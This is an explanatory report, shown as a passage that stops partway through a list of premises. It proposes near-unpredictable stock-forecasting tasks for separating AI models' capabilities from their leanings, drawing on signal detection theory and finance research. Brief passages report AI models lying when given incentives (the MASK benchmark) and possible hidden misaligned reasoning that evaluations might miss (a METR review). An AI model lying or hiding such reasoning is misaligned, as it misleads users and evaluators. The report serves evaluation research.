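# Using near-unpredictable tasks to separate what AI models are disposed to say from what they are able to do

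## The proposal and the distinction it rests on

AI developers and safety researchers want to know how well a language model does a task and which way it tends to answer when several answers are open to it. Most tests combine the two in one score. One proposal for separating them is to ask models questions that nobody can answer much better than by guessing, such as whether a particular share price will be higher in a month. Skill barely helps with such questions, so if two models keep answering them differently, the difference may well reflect a bias.

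Suppose two models, A and B, each label the same 400 stocks "up" or "down" for the coming month. By the end of the month, 200 have risen and 200 have fallen.

| | "Up" calls | Right | "Down" calls | Right | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 280 | 140 | 120 | 60 | 200 |
| Model B | 180 | 90 | 220 | 110 | 200 |

Both models are right half the time. But A answered "up" for 70% of the stocks and B for 45%, and no accuracy score will ever show it. If a model's calls have no connection with what the stocks do, its expected accuracy is

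$$q\,u + (1-q)(1-u),$$

where $q$ is the share of "up" calls and $u$ is the share of stocks that rise. With $u = 0.5$ this comes to 0.5 for every possible $q$. Even with $u = 0.53$, A's expected accuracy is 51.2% and B's is 49.7%, and 400 stocks are far too few to detect a gap that small (its standard error is about 3.5 points). The gap in "up" calls is 25 points, roughly seven times its standard error if the calls are independent of one another.

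Something similar has happened with real models. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded their daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. Claude's calls were right 54.0% of the time, Gemini's 53.6% and DeepSeek's 56.0%, judged by each stock's move over roughly the next trading month. Sell calls made up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's.

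But those figures overstate the parallel. In calm markets the accuracies varied more, from 48.1% for Claude to 55.8% for DeepSeek. The models also weren't compared on the same questions, because the ledger leaves out "hold" answers. On days when all three called the same stock, they all said Buy more than 95% of the time, so most of DeepSeek's Sells must have come where at least one of the others made no call. A clean comparison has to ask every model the same questions and require each one to answer.

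### Competence and disposition

Competence here means how well a system does a task as the task gets harder. Many papers call this capability. A disposition is a stable tendency to answer one way rather than another for reasons other than ability. Researchers in AI evaluation usually call this propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

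The most careful account of the distinction is in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* by Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026). They use "disposition" for both what a model is able to do and what it tends to do. They start with a stock example from philosophy, a wine glass. The glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. In their view, claims about AI systems, like claims about fragility, are about what would happen under given conditions. Saying that a model is good at arithmetic means that it would answer correctly if given problems of a certain difficulty. Saying that it has little tendency to help with bomb-making means that it would rarely help even if the situation gave it strong reasons to.

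What separates the two is the kind of condition that matters. Competence varies with the demands of the task, and propensity varies with the incentives in the situation. Voudouris and colleagues write both as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$, given measurable features of the situation $\pi$ and the system's own properties $\theta$. For arithmetic, $v$ is a correct final answer, and $\pi$ might hold the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. For a readiness to give advice that the model's rules forbid, $v$ is giving the advice, and $\pi$ might hold how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems, and whether anyone appears to be watching.

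A measurement then has to recover the function. Voudouris and colleagues ask for four steps: specify the system under test (the bare model, or the model with its filters and tools), form a hypothesis about which features of the situation matter, put those features on a scale before testing, and vary them while recording how often the behaviour occurs. A single average skips nearly all of this. They compare using such an average to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with no theory of heat, by dipping in some marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. If five of the eight indicators react, the tea's temperature is recorded as "62.5%". The number rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

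This objection also applies to the example of the 400 stocks. Model A's 70% is an average over one set of stocks under one wording of the question, and it could be an accident of that set or that wording. Measuring a disposition also requires the share of "up" calls under other conditions, such as when the prompt says that a missed fall costs twice as much as a missed rise, or when the user already owns the shares.

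A lean towards "up" may not be a propensity in Voudouris and colleagues' sense, because it might stay the same whatever the incentives. Their definition could still cover it, since they say that demands and incentives need not be the only two families of conditions. It fits more easily under the broader definition in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which counts any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, including biases and stylistic preferences. This report uses "disposition" in a sense closer to the broader one, but keeps the requirement that conditions be varied.

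### How ordinary benchmarks mix the two

A wrong answer on a benchmark can come from inability or from a preference, and the score is the same either way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that prefers red and has to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the system fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, it chooses correctly. Someone who saw only the scores could reasonably conclude that the system has trouble comparing close numbers, even though it can compare them correctly.

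Conversely, competence can be mistaken for a good disposition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests presented as measures of honesty mostly measure whether a model's beliefs are correct. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements, so it looks more honest even if it is just as willing to lie. Their own test asks about the same fact with one prompt that gives the model a reason to lie and several neutral prompts that establish what it believes. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true.

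Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, scored separately, fell (−0.60). A test that merged the two scores would have shown progress on honesty where there was none. The negative correlation does not establish that scale makes models dishonest, because the models also differed in how their developers trained them after the initial training.

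Some current tests routinely report separate numbers. For AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports both accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which tracks how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer. In one round of results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, because it almost always declines to answer, not because it knows a lot.

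### The proposal

The proposal is to choose tasks where competence cannot show, and to read the disposition off what remains. A near-unpredictable task is one in which the available information says almost nothing about the outcome, so that no forecaster does much better than a constant guess. Suppose several models face the same set of such tasks, in the same words. A stronger model has no way to turn its strength into better answers, because there are no better answers to be had from the information. If one model still predicts gains far more often than another, superior insight into the outcomes can't be the reason. Stock returns are the obvious material, since economists have spent decades trying to predict them with very little success. (The opposite strategy, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues follow, is to use tasks so easy that every model can do them.)

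Research on investment advice has already used a version of this approach, creating uncertainty by balancing the evidence. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling a stock, with each argument predicting a price move of the same size. The models made ten decisions on each of 427 stocks, with the arguments shuffled each time. Because the evidence was tied, the researchers reasoned, the choice must come from the model's own preference. They scored preference as the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. Averaged by market sector, scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 for Llama4-Scout and from 0.34 to 0.48 for GPT-4.1. Random choices would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1's preferences are weaker than its scores suggest.

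Because that design drops the sign, its score measures how one-sided a model is about a stock but not which side it favours. The tie also depends on the arguments for each side being equally persuasive, and another language model wrote them. If its cases for buying were slightly more persuasive, every model under test would seem to lean towards buying. A near-unpredictable task removes the need to manufacture a tie, but the problem of where to put zero remains.

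This problem hardly arises for competence, because more is better, whereas a disposition can be excessive in either direction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an overly risk-averse model takes the first option, a reckless one takes the third, and a good answer requires a tolerance for risk between the two. Measuring a leaning in forecasts needs a similar middle point, which three terms help to define.

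- The base rate is how often an outcome occurs overall. In the example of the 400 stocks, the base rate of a rise is 50%.
- The benchmark answer is what an unbiased forecaster would say, given the same information and the same scoring rule.
- The tilt is the signed gap between a model's answers and the benchmark answer. If the benchmark answer is to call half the stocks "up", A has a tilt of +20 percentage points and B has a tilt of −5.

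The base rate and the benchmark answer often differ. For example, a forecaster who knows only that 51% of stocks rise should give each stock a 51% probability of rising. If the forecaster is paid for each correct call, however, the best answer is "up" every time, and giving it would not be a sign of optimism.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, provide empirical numbers for the first and last of these terms and illustrate why the task has to be unpredictable. They had models look up prices and news and then forecast returns on S&P 500 stocks. Gains occurred in 51% of the 396 test tasks. Three leading models predicted gains in 69% to 70% of them, and two smaller untrained models did so in 72% and 76%. Measured against the base rate, the models' tilt was +18 to +25 percentage points.

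These tasks were far from unpredictable, however. Guo and colleagues had kept only cases where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened, and GPT-5.6 got the direction right 78.2% of the time. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about nine in ten of its mistakes were falls that it had predicted as gains. A leaning towards predicting gains could produce this pattern, but so could being bad at finding or weighing bad news. The effects of training are just as ambiguous. When Guo and colleagues trained the larger of the two smaller models, its share of predicted gains fell from 72% to 54% and its accuracy on direction rose from 67.9% to 78.3%. The training may have removed a bias, or it may have taught the model to recognise a stock in trouble. When the trouble is visible in the evidence, these two figures aren't enough to tell which happened.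 If the evidence had contained no information about the outcome, better reading of it could not have produced the improvement.

### Why evaluators want the two apart

A capable model with a leaning fails differently from an incapable one. Suppose an investor bets a dollar on each of the 400 calls, choosing a rise or a fall as the model directs. With Model A, the investor bets $160 more on rises than on falls, and with Model B, $40 more on falls than on rises. If the calls carry no information and stocks then drop by 10% on average, the investor can expect to lose about $16 with Model A and gain about $4 with Model B. If a model guessed with no leaning, the bets would roughly cancel out.

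Taking a majority vote among several models, the usual remedy for unreliable judges, also fails to remove a leaning they share. If three models are each right 60.1% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 64.9% of the time. Zhang found that the majority of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek was right only 59.9% of the time, no better than a single model. All three nearly always said Buy, so they tended to make the same mistakes, and adding more models with the same lean would not have helped.

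More capability does not reliably help either. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It is able to produce the best allocation, and does when gender and age are not factors, but otherwise its allocations are consistently unfair or wasteful. There is no obvious reason why training it to be a better scheduler would remove the bias.

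The distinction matters more for safety, because a reassuring result may reflect what a model is unable to do rather than what it is disposed to do. When METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, it thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's tests would miss. It considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. That is a sensible reason to worry less about one model, but it weakens with each more capable successor. A direct measurement of the disposition would not weaken in this way, though it would need repeating for each new model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* notes that the EU's Code of Practice for AI also suggests considering propensities.

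Researchers disagree about how much of the risk comes from stable leanings. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, and that in several settings larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones. It predicts failures that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, many AI failures will have no consistent direction, and measuring tilt will miss them, because mistakes that fall equally on both sides leave the tilt at zero.

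## How unpredictable stock returns are

If a model gets half of its "up" and "down" calls right, the outcomes may be random, or the evidence might contain a good answer that the model can't find. In the second case, a stronger model could do better, and a difference between the two models' answers could come from skill. The model may also have seen some of the outcomes in its training data. A model that remembers 5% of the outcomes and guesses the rest will be right 52.5% of the time, which is hard to tell from pure guessing with only 400 stocks. If most of the outcomes it remembers are famous rallies, it will also say "up" more often, which will look like optimism.

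### Chance scores on a task that experts can do

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, nearly all within the range that guessing would produce. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agreed with the preferred answers 77% of the time, so the models' low scores don't show that the pairs were near-unpredictable.

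Ten researchers scored the proposals, and their initial preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among the revised judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale and drew most of them from proposals that answered different questions. Because of this filtering, the 77% doesn't apply to research proposals in general, but the models were tested on the same pairs.

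Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best, with 60% accuracy. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. No forecaster can reliably do worse than chance on a random outcome, so unless the low score is an accident of the small sample, those 18 pairs contained usable information and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. Baig and colleagues found a likely reason: models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, although their instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of two proposals also moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

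Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. Extra effort shouldn't help on a random task, but the margin of error for each score is about ten points. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that *TASTE* gave both sides too little to work with, since the humans had roughly ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 had few tokens and no web search.

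These scores also don't mean that models lack research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could design experiments and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline. Its efficiency was equivalent to matching an expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments. A model scoring at chance on one test is therefore poor evidence that the task is unpredictable. It would be better evidence if many well-equipped forecasters had failed over a long period, especially if there were a reason to expect them to keep failing.

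### The record of return forecasting

Stock returns are hard to predict from public information. If investors could tell from it that a share would rise next month, they would buy now and push up the price until most of the expected gain was gone. Predictors also seem to weaken once people know about them. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that earlier papers had linked to differences in returns between stocks. Compared with the period each original study covered, returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower after that period ended and 58% lower after publication.

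Economists usually measure forecasting success with the out-of-sample R²,

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2},$$

where $r_t$ is the actual return, $\hat r_t$ is the forecast and $\bar r_t$ is a simple benchmark forecast, often the average return up to that date. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who does no better than the benchmark scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. "Out of sample" means that the forecaster fits a model to earlier data and tests it on later data. Anyone who tries enough variables will find some that fit the past by luck, so a good fit to the original data proves little.

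Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined the best-known predictors of the equity premium, which is the stock market's return above that of safe assets. The predictors had mostly done poorly for 30 years, in sample and out of sample. In an earlier version of the paper, Welch and Goyal wrote that none of the variables would have helped a real investor predict the premium better than its historical average did, and that most would have done harm.

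*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) updated the earlier study and reached a similar conclusion. It added 29 variables from 26 later papers and extended the data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had statistical support even in sample, and half of the others did poorly out of sample. Of the remaining variables, ten at most, a small number still performed reasonably well, so the record doesn't show that market returns are completely unpredictable.

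Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, were more optimistic. They ruled out forecasts that made little economic sense, such as a negative equity premium, and found that many of the usual predictors then beat the historical average. The gains in R² were tiny, but they argued that tiny gains can be valuable. The right comparison is with $S^2$, the square of the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation). If an investor trades off average return against variance and adjusts holdings to the forecast, the expected excess return goes up by a proportion of roughly

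$$\frac{R^2}{S^2}.$$

For example, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 gives a monthly $S^2$ of about 1.3%. A monthly R² of 0.4% would then raise the investor's expected excess return by about 30%. So a forecast can be economically important even when returns are nearly unpredictable.

For individual stocks, the standard comparison of machine-learning methods is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* by Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020). They used data on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016, with more than 900 predictors, and tested the forecasts on the last 30 years. An ordinary regression on all the predictors had a monthly R² of −3.46%. Methods based on decision trees reached 0.33% to 0.34%, and the best neural network reached 0.40%. These figures depend on the benchmark, which here is a forecast of zero. Using each stock's past average return instead would have raised every method's R²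 by about three percentage points, because that average is so noisy that it's easy to beat.

Researchers still disagree about whether much more complex models can predict returns better. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) reports that models with thousands of parameters could time the US market profitably, even when each was fitted to only 12 months of data. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) argues that such a model's forecast is a weighted average of the past 12 months' returns, with most of the weight on recent months. The model therefore predicts that the recent trend will continue, which happened to work in the historical data. When Nagel ran the method on artificial data in which returns tended to reverse, it kept following the trend and did badly. If Nagel is right, a fixed tendency to extrapolate was mistaken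 for skill, and the same could happen with a language model.

### From R² to the share of right calls

Most of the tests of language models discussed so far count right and wrong calls, so it helps to convert R² into accuracy. Suppose that the return and the forecast both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and that the forecaster makes the best use of the signal. The correlation between forecast and return is then $\sqrt{R^2}$, and the chance that they have the same sign is

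$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi}.$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. A change of coordinates makes the joint distribution of forecast and return circular, and the cases with matching signs then fill two opposite wedges. With no correlation, each wedge is a quarter of the circle, so the signs match half the time. Correlation widens each wedge by $\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}$.

| R² | Chance of the right sign |
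| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 51.0% |
| 0.4% | 52.0% |
| 1% | 53.2% |
| 5% | 57.2% |
| 20% | 64.8% |
| 60% | 78.2% |

The best network in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's comparison would thus get the direction right about 52% of the time. On 400 stocks, that's eight more correct calls than coin flips would average, but luck alone typically moves the total by about ten. Detecting an edge this small, or ruling it out, takes thousands of independent calls.

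The bottom row of the table shows GPT-5.6's accuracy on the stock tasks of Guo and colleagues, who kept only cases where the evidence pointed towards the outcome. This accuracy corresponds to an R² of about 60%, or 150 times that of the best network. This rough comparison gives an idea of how far their filter moved the task away from ordinary stock forecasting.

Real returns don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly. They have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and R² depends heavily on those extremes, while a correct call adds the same amount to accuracy whether the gain is 1% or 40%. The average return also isn't zero, so a forecaster can beat 50% accuracy with no signal.

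### What a forecaster can still know

Stocks go up on average, and the market is more likely to rise over longer periods because the average return grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. If returns were normally distributed with a monthly average of 0.7% and a monthly standard deviation of 4.5%, the market would rise on 51% of days, in 56% of months and in 70% of years. The US market has risen somewhat more often than this, in about 60% of months and 75% of years. Returns over longer horizons are also somewhat easier to predict from other variables. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's R² figures were several times as large for annual returns as for monthly ones.

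Bessembinder (2018), in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, found that only 47.8% of monthly returns on individual US stocks since 1926 beat the return on one-month Treasury bills. The average stock return was still well above the bill return, because a few very large gains outweighed many modest losses. A forecaster can therefore expect a positive average return and still think that a given stock will probably trail Treasury bills in a given month. The right base rate depends on whether the question is about an index or a single company, and on whether "up" means above zero or above a safe return.

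The base rate also depends on which stocks and months the tester picks. Stocks tend to move together, so most of the 400 might rise in one month and most might fall in the next. Claude almost always said Buy, so the 54.0% accuracy that Zhang recorded for it had to be close to the share of stocks that rose and is not evidence of skill.

Leaving out companies that failed or merged also distorts the base rate, usually upwards. This is called survivorship bias. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that only 1.2% of 164 papers on language models in finance mentioned it. They point out that even the choice of questions can introduce it. A tester who picks companies by how much news they generate will seldom ask about one that quietly left the market.

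Recent prices also contain a little information. Jegadeesh (1990), in *Evidence of Predictable Behavior of Security Returns*, sorted US stocks into ten groups by forecast return, based mainly on their returns in earlier months. From 1934 to 1987, the group with the highest forecast returns beat the group with the lowest by about 2.5 percentage points a month. Part of this gap came from short-term reversal, the tendency of last month's losers to do slightly better than last month's winners. The effect has been weaker in recent decades, especially among large companies. Over periods of about three to twelve months, winners have historically tended to keep winning. A model that predicts a recent price trend will continue could therefore be mistaken over one month but using a small, real regularity over a longer period.

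News is probably the biggest threat to the assumption that nobody can do better than chance. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) asked GPT-4o whether 100,000 news items were good or bad for the company's share price, and recorded how much probability the model put on its answer. In the fifth of cases where the model was most confident, its answer matched the direction of that day's price move 64.7% of the time, compared with about 51% in the least confident fifth. The price move was measured from the market's opening to its close, and the news came out in between, so this wasn't forecasting.

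Their second experiment did involve forecasting. The model read overnight news, and Chen and colleagues measured how the stocks moved between the next open and close. A portfolio that bought the stocks with good news and bet against those with bad news had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 4.24, which is extremely high. Using only the confident predictions raised the ratio to 5.15. The low-confidence predictions earned returns indistinguishable from zero.

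The confident predictions did especially well in small, thinly traded stocks with little press or analyst coverage, where prices seem to absorb news slowly. Most of the profit came from bets that prices would fall. A model that reads bad news well will rightly predict more falls than one that doesn't, so if the test uses small companies with fresh news, a difference in how often two models predict a rise could well reflect reading skill rather than tilt. Using large companies, a one-month horizon and no fresh news would make that explanation much less likely.

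### Outcomes the model has already seen

All of these estimates assume a forecaster who doesn't know the future. A language model may appear to have foresight because its training data includes reports of what happened next, a problem called look-ahead bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of a July 28, 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. A model could try to estimate what the loan was worth to the company, but its training data might already include the next day's news that the shares had risen by more than 300%.

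Their test starts by estimating how familiar a prompt is to the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Common words get high probabilities in any text, so they reveal little about whether the model has seen the passage before. Gao and colleagues therefore take only the least probable 20% of tokens and average their probabilities:

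$$\text{LAP} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \log P(w_n \mid w_{<n})\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of those tokens. They call the result lookahead propensity. An unfamiliar text usually contains some tokens that the model finds very surprising, and these pull the score down. The next step is to check whether the model's forecasts work better on familiar prompts. In a regression of returns on forecasts, this shows up as a positive coefficient on the product of forecast and familiarity.

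Researchers tested this with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, using company headlines and next-day returns. A forecast one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 0.197 percentage points higher. When familiarity was one standard deviation higher, that association grew by 0.077 points, more than a third of its original size.

Familiar headlines might be easier to interpret, which would produce the same pattern even if the model remembered no outcomes. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with an older model, Llama 2, on news from after the model's release. The link between familiarity and accuracy was no longer statistically significant, but it should have persisted if ease of interpretation were the whole explanation. However, their measure of familiarity is imperfect. In earlier tests, the method gave a text from the training data a higher score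 than an unseen text only 72% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found less reason to worry about memorisation in GPT-4o. When they asked the model to recall past returns with no other context, it was more confident when it was right. If it were relying on memory, it should therefore be unusually confident about news from before its training data ended. But its average confidence was about the same in the year before that date and the year after. This check is less direct than comparing accuracy, and averaging could hide a few memorised events. Still, the two results suggest that the size of the problem varies with the model and the task.

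One remedy is to remove company names, dates and other identifying details from the prompt, so that the model can't match the question to an outcome it has memorised. Gao and colleagues describe the results of such methods as mixed. A model may still recognise Kodak from a description of a camera maker with a large government loan. Anonymising can also hide the dispositions a test is meant to measure. Kong and colleagues cite findings that language models favour large companies when the evidence conflicts. If part of that preference depends on recognising the company, a test with anonymous companies will miss that part.

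Another option is to train models only on text from before a given date. Researchers have done this with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but doing it year by year for a leading model would cost far too much. In *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, Jeff Shen of the investment firm BlackRock compares the approach to training a model to the level of a high-school student. Testing these specially trained models also can't show what the models people use are disposed to say.

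The remaining option is to use returns from after the model's training. This is the cleanest method in principle, but it requires knowing when the training data end. Kong and colleagues report that some models have produced specific information about events after their stated cutoff, and developers don't always disclose later updates. Models with web access can also find later information through search. Even a search restricted to documents from before 2020 can return material that reflects the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, because websites edit old pages and search engines rank them using later information.

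The safest approach is to record the answers before the outcomes exist. This is slow, because a tester who asks about monthly returns has to wait a month for each new set of outcomes. But it ensures that no model has memorized the outcomes, whereas past returns may be unseen by one model and familiar to another with later training data. Models may still differ in how well they use news or price patterns. Testers therefore have to check separately for each model whether the questions are near-random, using the same prompts and tools as in the comparison.

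## The argument from one-sided answers to dispositions

Model A answered "up" for 70% of the 400 stocks, Model B for 45%, and both were right half the time. To infer the models' dispositions from these results, a tester must measure how one-sided each model's answers are and then rule out other explanations for the one-sidedness. Psychologists already use such a measure for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone was present or whether a word appeared on an earlier list.

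### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory treats a yes-or-no answer as the result of comparing evidence with a threshold, called the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores at least 10 on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the criterion. Children with the disorder tend to score higher than children without it, but the two groups' scores overlap. If the psychologist raised the criterion to 12, fewer healthy children would be wrongly diagnosed, but more children with the disorder would be missed. The change would not affect how well the checklist separates the two groups.

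With a stock forecast, the evidence is whatever the model makes of the prompt, and the tester sees only the answer. Two shares describe the results. The hit rate $H$ is the share of rising stocks that the model called "up", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of falling stocks that it called "up". From these come the two measures

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for risers and the average evidence for fallers. The criterion measure, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. A negative $c$ means a lean towards "up". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

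*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people who each try to pick out 25 faces they have seen before from a set of 50. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 84%. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 74%. Their $d'$ is about the same, at 2, even though the second person's lower accuracy suggests a worse memory. They differ in $c$, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second, who says "old" much more readily.

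Someone with no memory of the faces who says "old" every time will score 50%. A forecaster of unpredictable stocks is in the same position. If the input contains no information about the outcome, the evidence has the same distribution for risers as for fallers, so the same share of each will exceed the threshold. Both rates then equal $q$, the overall share of "up" calls, and the formulas reduce to

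$$d' = 0, \qquad c = -z(q).$$

Model A called 70% of the risers and 70% of the fallers "up" (140 of 200 in each case), so its $c$ is $-z(0.7) \approx -0.52$. Model B's is about +0.13. A tester who already knows that $d'$ is zero can calculate $c$ from the model's answers before the outcomes are known.

As the example of the 400 stocks showed, accuracy can't reveal this lean when half the stocks rise. Rearranging the earlier formula for expected accuracy, with $p$ as the share of stocks that rise, gives

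$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2p-1)(2q-1)}{2}.$$

A teaching note from the University of Birmingham gives an equivalent formula for tests with equal numbers of both outcomes, in which accuracy is $0.5 + (H-F)/2$. Accuracy on such tests depends only on the gap between the two rates, which is zero for both models. In a month when 60% of stocks rise, A's expected accuracy would be 54% and B's 49%. In a month when 40% rise, the figures would be 46% and 51%. Accuracy does respond to a model's lean in these months, but the effect can be mistaken for skill or incompetence, depending on whether most stocks rose.

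Real models can also have similar accuracy and opposite leanings. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that tests whether a model uses a software tool only when it should. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 65% and Phi-3.5-mini had 64%, but Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The paper also introduces a test of whether models can judge if a given action makes sense, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Twelve of the 44 models tested were poor at telling good actions from bad ones. Their shares of "Yes" answers covered almost the whole possible range, so knowing that a model is bad at the task is little help in predicting which way it will lean.

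The formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence is normally distributed and equally spread out for both outcomes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the second assumption on three language models over 168,000 trials with factual questions, and found that it did not hold for any of them. For the models trained to follow instructions, the evidence for one kind of item was roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as spread out as for the other. When the spreads differ, $d'$ changes as the criterion moves, even if the model's ability stays the same.

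If the outcome is unpredictable, this doesn't matter, because the evidence has the same distribution for risers and fallers, whatever its shape. But equal hit and false-alarm rates don't prove that a task is unpredictable. If the evidence is more spread out for risers than for fallers, the two rates can be equal at one threshold and different at every other. Yes-or-no answers give the rates at only one threshold, so it's better to ask for probabilities and compare the two groups at many thresholds.

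A model that says "up" every time causes a smaller problem, because $z(1)$ is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to each of the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each of the counts of risers and fallers. With this correction, the same behaviour gives a $c$ of −2.81 on 400 stocks but −2.07 on 50, so testers should also report the uncorrected share of "up" calls.

### The five premises

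The conclusion that Model A has a disposition to predict gains depends on five premises.

1. The inputs contain almost no information about the outcome for any of the models tested.

A few hundred stocks are too few to establish this. Model A's 400 calls are compatible with any $d'$ between about −0.26 and +0.26. The best neural network in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's comparison, at about 52% accuracy, would have a $d'$ of only 0.1, which is within that range. A model that gives one-sided answers may also have an ability that a more detailed question would bring out.

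*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a case of hidden ability. Four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from students or from an AI. None of them answered "AI" for more than 16% of the messages under any of five prompts, although two of the models had written the AI messages. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings showed more ability than these answers suggested. When Laubrock used the ratings to compare an AI message with a human one, they put the two in the right order 69% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings got the order right only 20% to 34% of the time, which means that the model had detected a real difference but interpreted it the wrong way round. A lean towards "human" can't explain that, because it would affect both kinds of message alike.

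2. A tester can therefore say in advance how an unbiased forecaster would answer.

Even when the input is uninformative, the best answer depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. A criterion of zero is the unbiased choice only if rises and falls are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad. Otherwise, one-sided answers may be right.

People move their criterion for good reasons. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust it to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov report that jurors require less evidence to convict when the likely sentence is lenient, which isn't a defect in their perception. Comparing two models avoids the need for a benchmark answer, but it can't show which of them is biased. Voudouris and colleagues also object to measurements that depend on which other systems are in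 the comparison, since adding another system doesn't change a model's disposition.

3. Departures from the benchmark answer, and differences between models, therefore don't come from competence.

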